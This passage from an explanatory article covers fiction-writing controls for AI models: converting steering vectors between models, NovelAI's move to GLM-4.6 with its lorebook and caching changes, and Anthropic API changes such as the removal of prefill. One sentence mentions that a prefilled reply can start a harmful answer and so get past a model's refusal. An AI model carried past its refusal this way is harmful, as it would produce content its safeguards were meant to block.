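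These two papers are compatible, because versions of one model are likely to have more in common than unrelated models do. Neither tested prose style. Sigurd and Kayra are completely different models, and for a player moving between them, the most useful part of a module is the list of books it was trained on, which can be used to train a replacement. Makers who followed OccultSage's advice had published that list, but the new model's owner would also have to allow training.

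### Moving a steering vector

Steering vectors are easier to replace. Hobbyists can reuse the same pairs of contrasting texts with different models, so they usually make a new vector from them for each model.

It is also possible to convert a vector. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) starts from the unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final activations to calculate the logit of each token. If u_i is the unembedding vector for token i in the old model and w_i is the one in the new model, the conversion needs a matrix A for which

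A × u_i ≈ w_i for as many tokens as possible

new steering vector = A × old steering vector

Suppose the old model has two numbers per token, with (1, 0) for "smiled" and (0, 1) for "cried". The new model has three, with (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The old sadness vector, (−2, 3), points away from "smiled" and towards "cried", so the converted vector is

−2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 3, 1) = (−4, 9, 1)

One matrix can match two words perfectly, but with thousands it can't fit every pair exactly, and the conversion works only if both models arrange the words similarly.

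The paper used this method to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. It also moved vectors between GPT-2 models of different sizes to make their output less toxic. In both cases the models belonged to one family and shared a tokenizer, so their tokens were easy to pair up. In the Llama test, the model chose between two options, which is very different from writing fiction. Panickssery and colleagues had already found that a vector could fail in that format and still change written answers, so a vector might also work in that format and fail to change written answers.

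*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites earlier work by Cao and others that also moved vectors between models in the same family. The paper itself kept the same model and changed the language. Its vector transferred well between languages that the model represented similarly and less well between others, and it worked best on text resembling its training data. Hobbyists found a similar limit when their vector against clichés had no effect on erotic fiction.

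Moving from a base model to its instruction-tuned version matters most to storytellers, but the best evidence concerns the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues' assistant axis came from instruction-tuned models and had a related effect on the base versions. A sadness vector from a base model might therefore still produce sadness after instruction tuning, but their experiment doesn't show how much of its strength it would keep or whether the assistant's habits would interfere.

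### NovelAI moves to an instruction-tuned model

Until 2025, NovelAI's main storytelling models all came from base models, including ones it had trained from scratch. Erato, its largest at the time, started as the base version of Llama 3 70B. NovelAI continued its training on hundreds of billions of tokens, then fine-tuned it on stories. On 25 September 2025, the company added GLM-4.5, an instruction-tuned model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and six days later it switched to GLM-4.6. It did not fine-tune either model, but it configured GLM-4.6 to limit undesirable behaviour.

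NovelAI could have chosen a base model again. Z.ai had released one two months earlier under a permissive licence (Willison, 2025, *GLM-4.5*). NovelAI doesn't explain its choice. An instruction-tuned model was probably usable sooner, since Xialong, the version fine-tuned on stories, took until 31 March 2026.

The change affected the controls as follows:

- NovelAI kept memory, the author's note, lorebooks, phrase biases, bans and instructions in curly braces.
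- It dropped the lorebook's placement settings and most sampling settings. GLM-4.6 also has no explicit support for the story header. Custom modules had already stopped at Euterpe and didn't return.
- It added conditions for lorebook entries on both GLM-4.6 and Xialong, and an editable system prompt and prefilled reply on GLM-4.6.

NovelAI's curly braces survived a change of model, though the mechanism behind them changed. On Clio and Kayra, an instruction in braces switched on a special module. On GLM, the brace marks the start of a user message, but players could keep typing instructions as they had before. If they typed nothing, according to *Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, the default instruction was "Write a story, or perhaps a poem."

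The same unofficial guide lists four sampling settings for GLM: randomness (NovelAI's name for temperature), top-k, nucleus (another name for top-p) and min-p. Older models had five more samplers, and players could change the order the software applied them in. NovelAI gives GLM a default list of biases, and players can add their own.

Players can no longer set the order of lorebook entries directly either. According to the guide, the software probably orders entries by creation date. The guide suggests duplicating them in the desired order, which is awkward in a large lorebook.

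The new conditions make up for some of this. An entry about a storm could load only once the story reaches its fiftieth step, or only while the author's note contains the word "night". Another condition activates an entry only on a particular NovelAI model, which is especially useful when changing models. A player could write Ned's description as plain prose for GLM-4.6 and as an attribute list for Xialong, and the software would load the right one. Kayra and Erato don't support conditions, so this wouldn't help a player who wanted to return to them.

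It is less clear whether the system prompt carried over to Xialong. NovelAI's documentation lists it as available only on GLM-4.6. Xialong may lack it because NovelAI's own training does the same job, or the page may be out of date.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

NovelAI explains only a few of these changes. For example, the story window grows from 28,672 to 36,864 tokens and then drops back. NovelAI says this lets players use as much context as possible while keeping the output fast, thanks to "some special optimizations".

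According to the unofficial guide, the benefit is caching. When a model processes a context, the software can store the intermediate results and reuse them on the next turn, but only up to the first token that has changed. If the software removed a few old paragraphs on every turn, the context would start differently each time and the model would have to process everything again. Removing 8,192 tokens at once avoids this for about 55 turns of 150 tokens each.

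Caching would also explain why players lost the placement settings, although NovelAI doesn't say so. In the new layout, the notes at the top rarely change. Keyword-triggered entries come near the end, so when they change, the software has to process only the entries and the last 2,000 tokens or so. The old settings let players place these entries near the top, where adding or removing one would spoil the cache for almost the whole story. The chat format is another possible reason, since the software has to fit each entry into a message of the right kind.

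The author's note suits caching well because it is short and near the end. Its place in the new layout may also be partly due to habit, since players had relied on it for years.

### What Anthropic accepts and rejects

Players who connect SillyTavern to a commercial service depend on that company's rules as well as its models. Anthropic's rules have changed a great deal in two years. In January 2025, it was still extending support for prefilled replies to requests that use tools, but thirteen months later it released a model that didn't accept prefilled replies.

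| Control | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reply | Unsupported on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and many later models | None in the release notes |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Other than default values cause an error on Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and many later models | None in the release notes |
| System message later in a conversation | Added with Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Instructions can change without spoiling the cache |
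| System message for one turn only | Added in September 2026, as a test feature | Reminders don't pile up or spoil the cache |

Without prefill, a player can't write "Mara opened the letter and" as the start of the model's reply and have the model finish the sentence. The player has to ask for a reply that begins that way. A plausible reason for removing prefill is that people can also use it to get past a refusal by starting a harmful answer for the model, though Anthropic's release notes don't mention this.

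The reason for restricting temperature is just as uncertain. Anthropic now adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to text from several models, and notes that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack it if the user changed the sampling settings. Fixed settings would make watermarking more reliable, but the restriction came months before these announcements, so the two may be unrelated. Players can no longer get more varied retries from the restricted models by raising the temperature.

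Anthropic's additions bring its service closer to interactive fiction tools. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that the top of the context is good for caching but a poor place for instructions that a developer later finds are needed. The single-turn version is almost exactly an author's note. The model sees it while writing the next reply, and then it stays in the record without using tokens. A program can send a new one every turn, which avoids the buildup of repeated prompts in Li and colleagues' experiment.

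Pydantic's *system reminders*, part of a toolkit for building agents, automatically adds a reminder at the end of a request, either on a fixed schedule or when rules in the program trigger one. SillyTavern's frequency setting also inserts its author's note on a fixed schedule.

The player can't choose the note's depth, however. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, such a message must follow a user message or a reply that ends with the result of certain tools, and it must either come last or be directly followed by the model's reply. NovelAI's layout for GLM would break these rules because it inserts the author's note into the model's text a few lines from the end. In an ordinary story, a new note can go only right after the player's latest input.

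Changing older text has become riskier too. Recent Claude models produce a record of their reasoning before they answer, and programs can send that record back on later turns. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to add to a conversation without editing earlier messages. If a program changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn, newer accounts get an error by default. Claude Fable 5.2 applies this rule to every account.

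This affects several of the players' habits, because correcting a sentence three turns back changes an earlier message, and so does moving an author's note forward. Regenerating the latest reply should cause no trouble, since everything before it stays the same. A program can have the service discard the old reasoning, which makes edits possible again and leaves the story in the context.

Editing also costs money. Opus 5.5 charges $4 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million read from the cache. Reading a 30,000-token story therefore costs 12 cents without the cache and 0.6 cents with it, a difference of more than $11 over 100 turns. Repeatedly changing a note near the beginning of the story would lose most of that saving.

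Other companies offer different controls, such as logit bias on some OpenAI models. Activation addition is possible in principle on any model with open weights, but GLM-4.5's 355 billion parameters would take up 710 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more memory than an ordinary home computer has.

The model can also change mid-conversation without the player choosing it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that a program may automatically switch to another model, for example after a refusal, and that the replacement may not accept mid-conversation system messages. Software that sends an author's note as a system message at that point needs a fallback, such as adding the note to the user's message.
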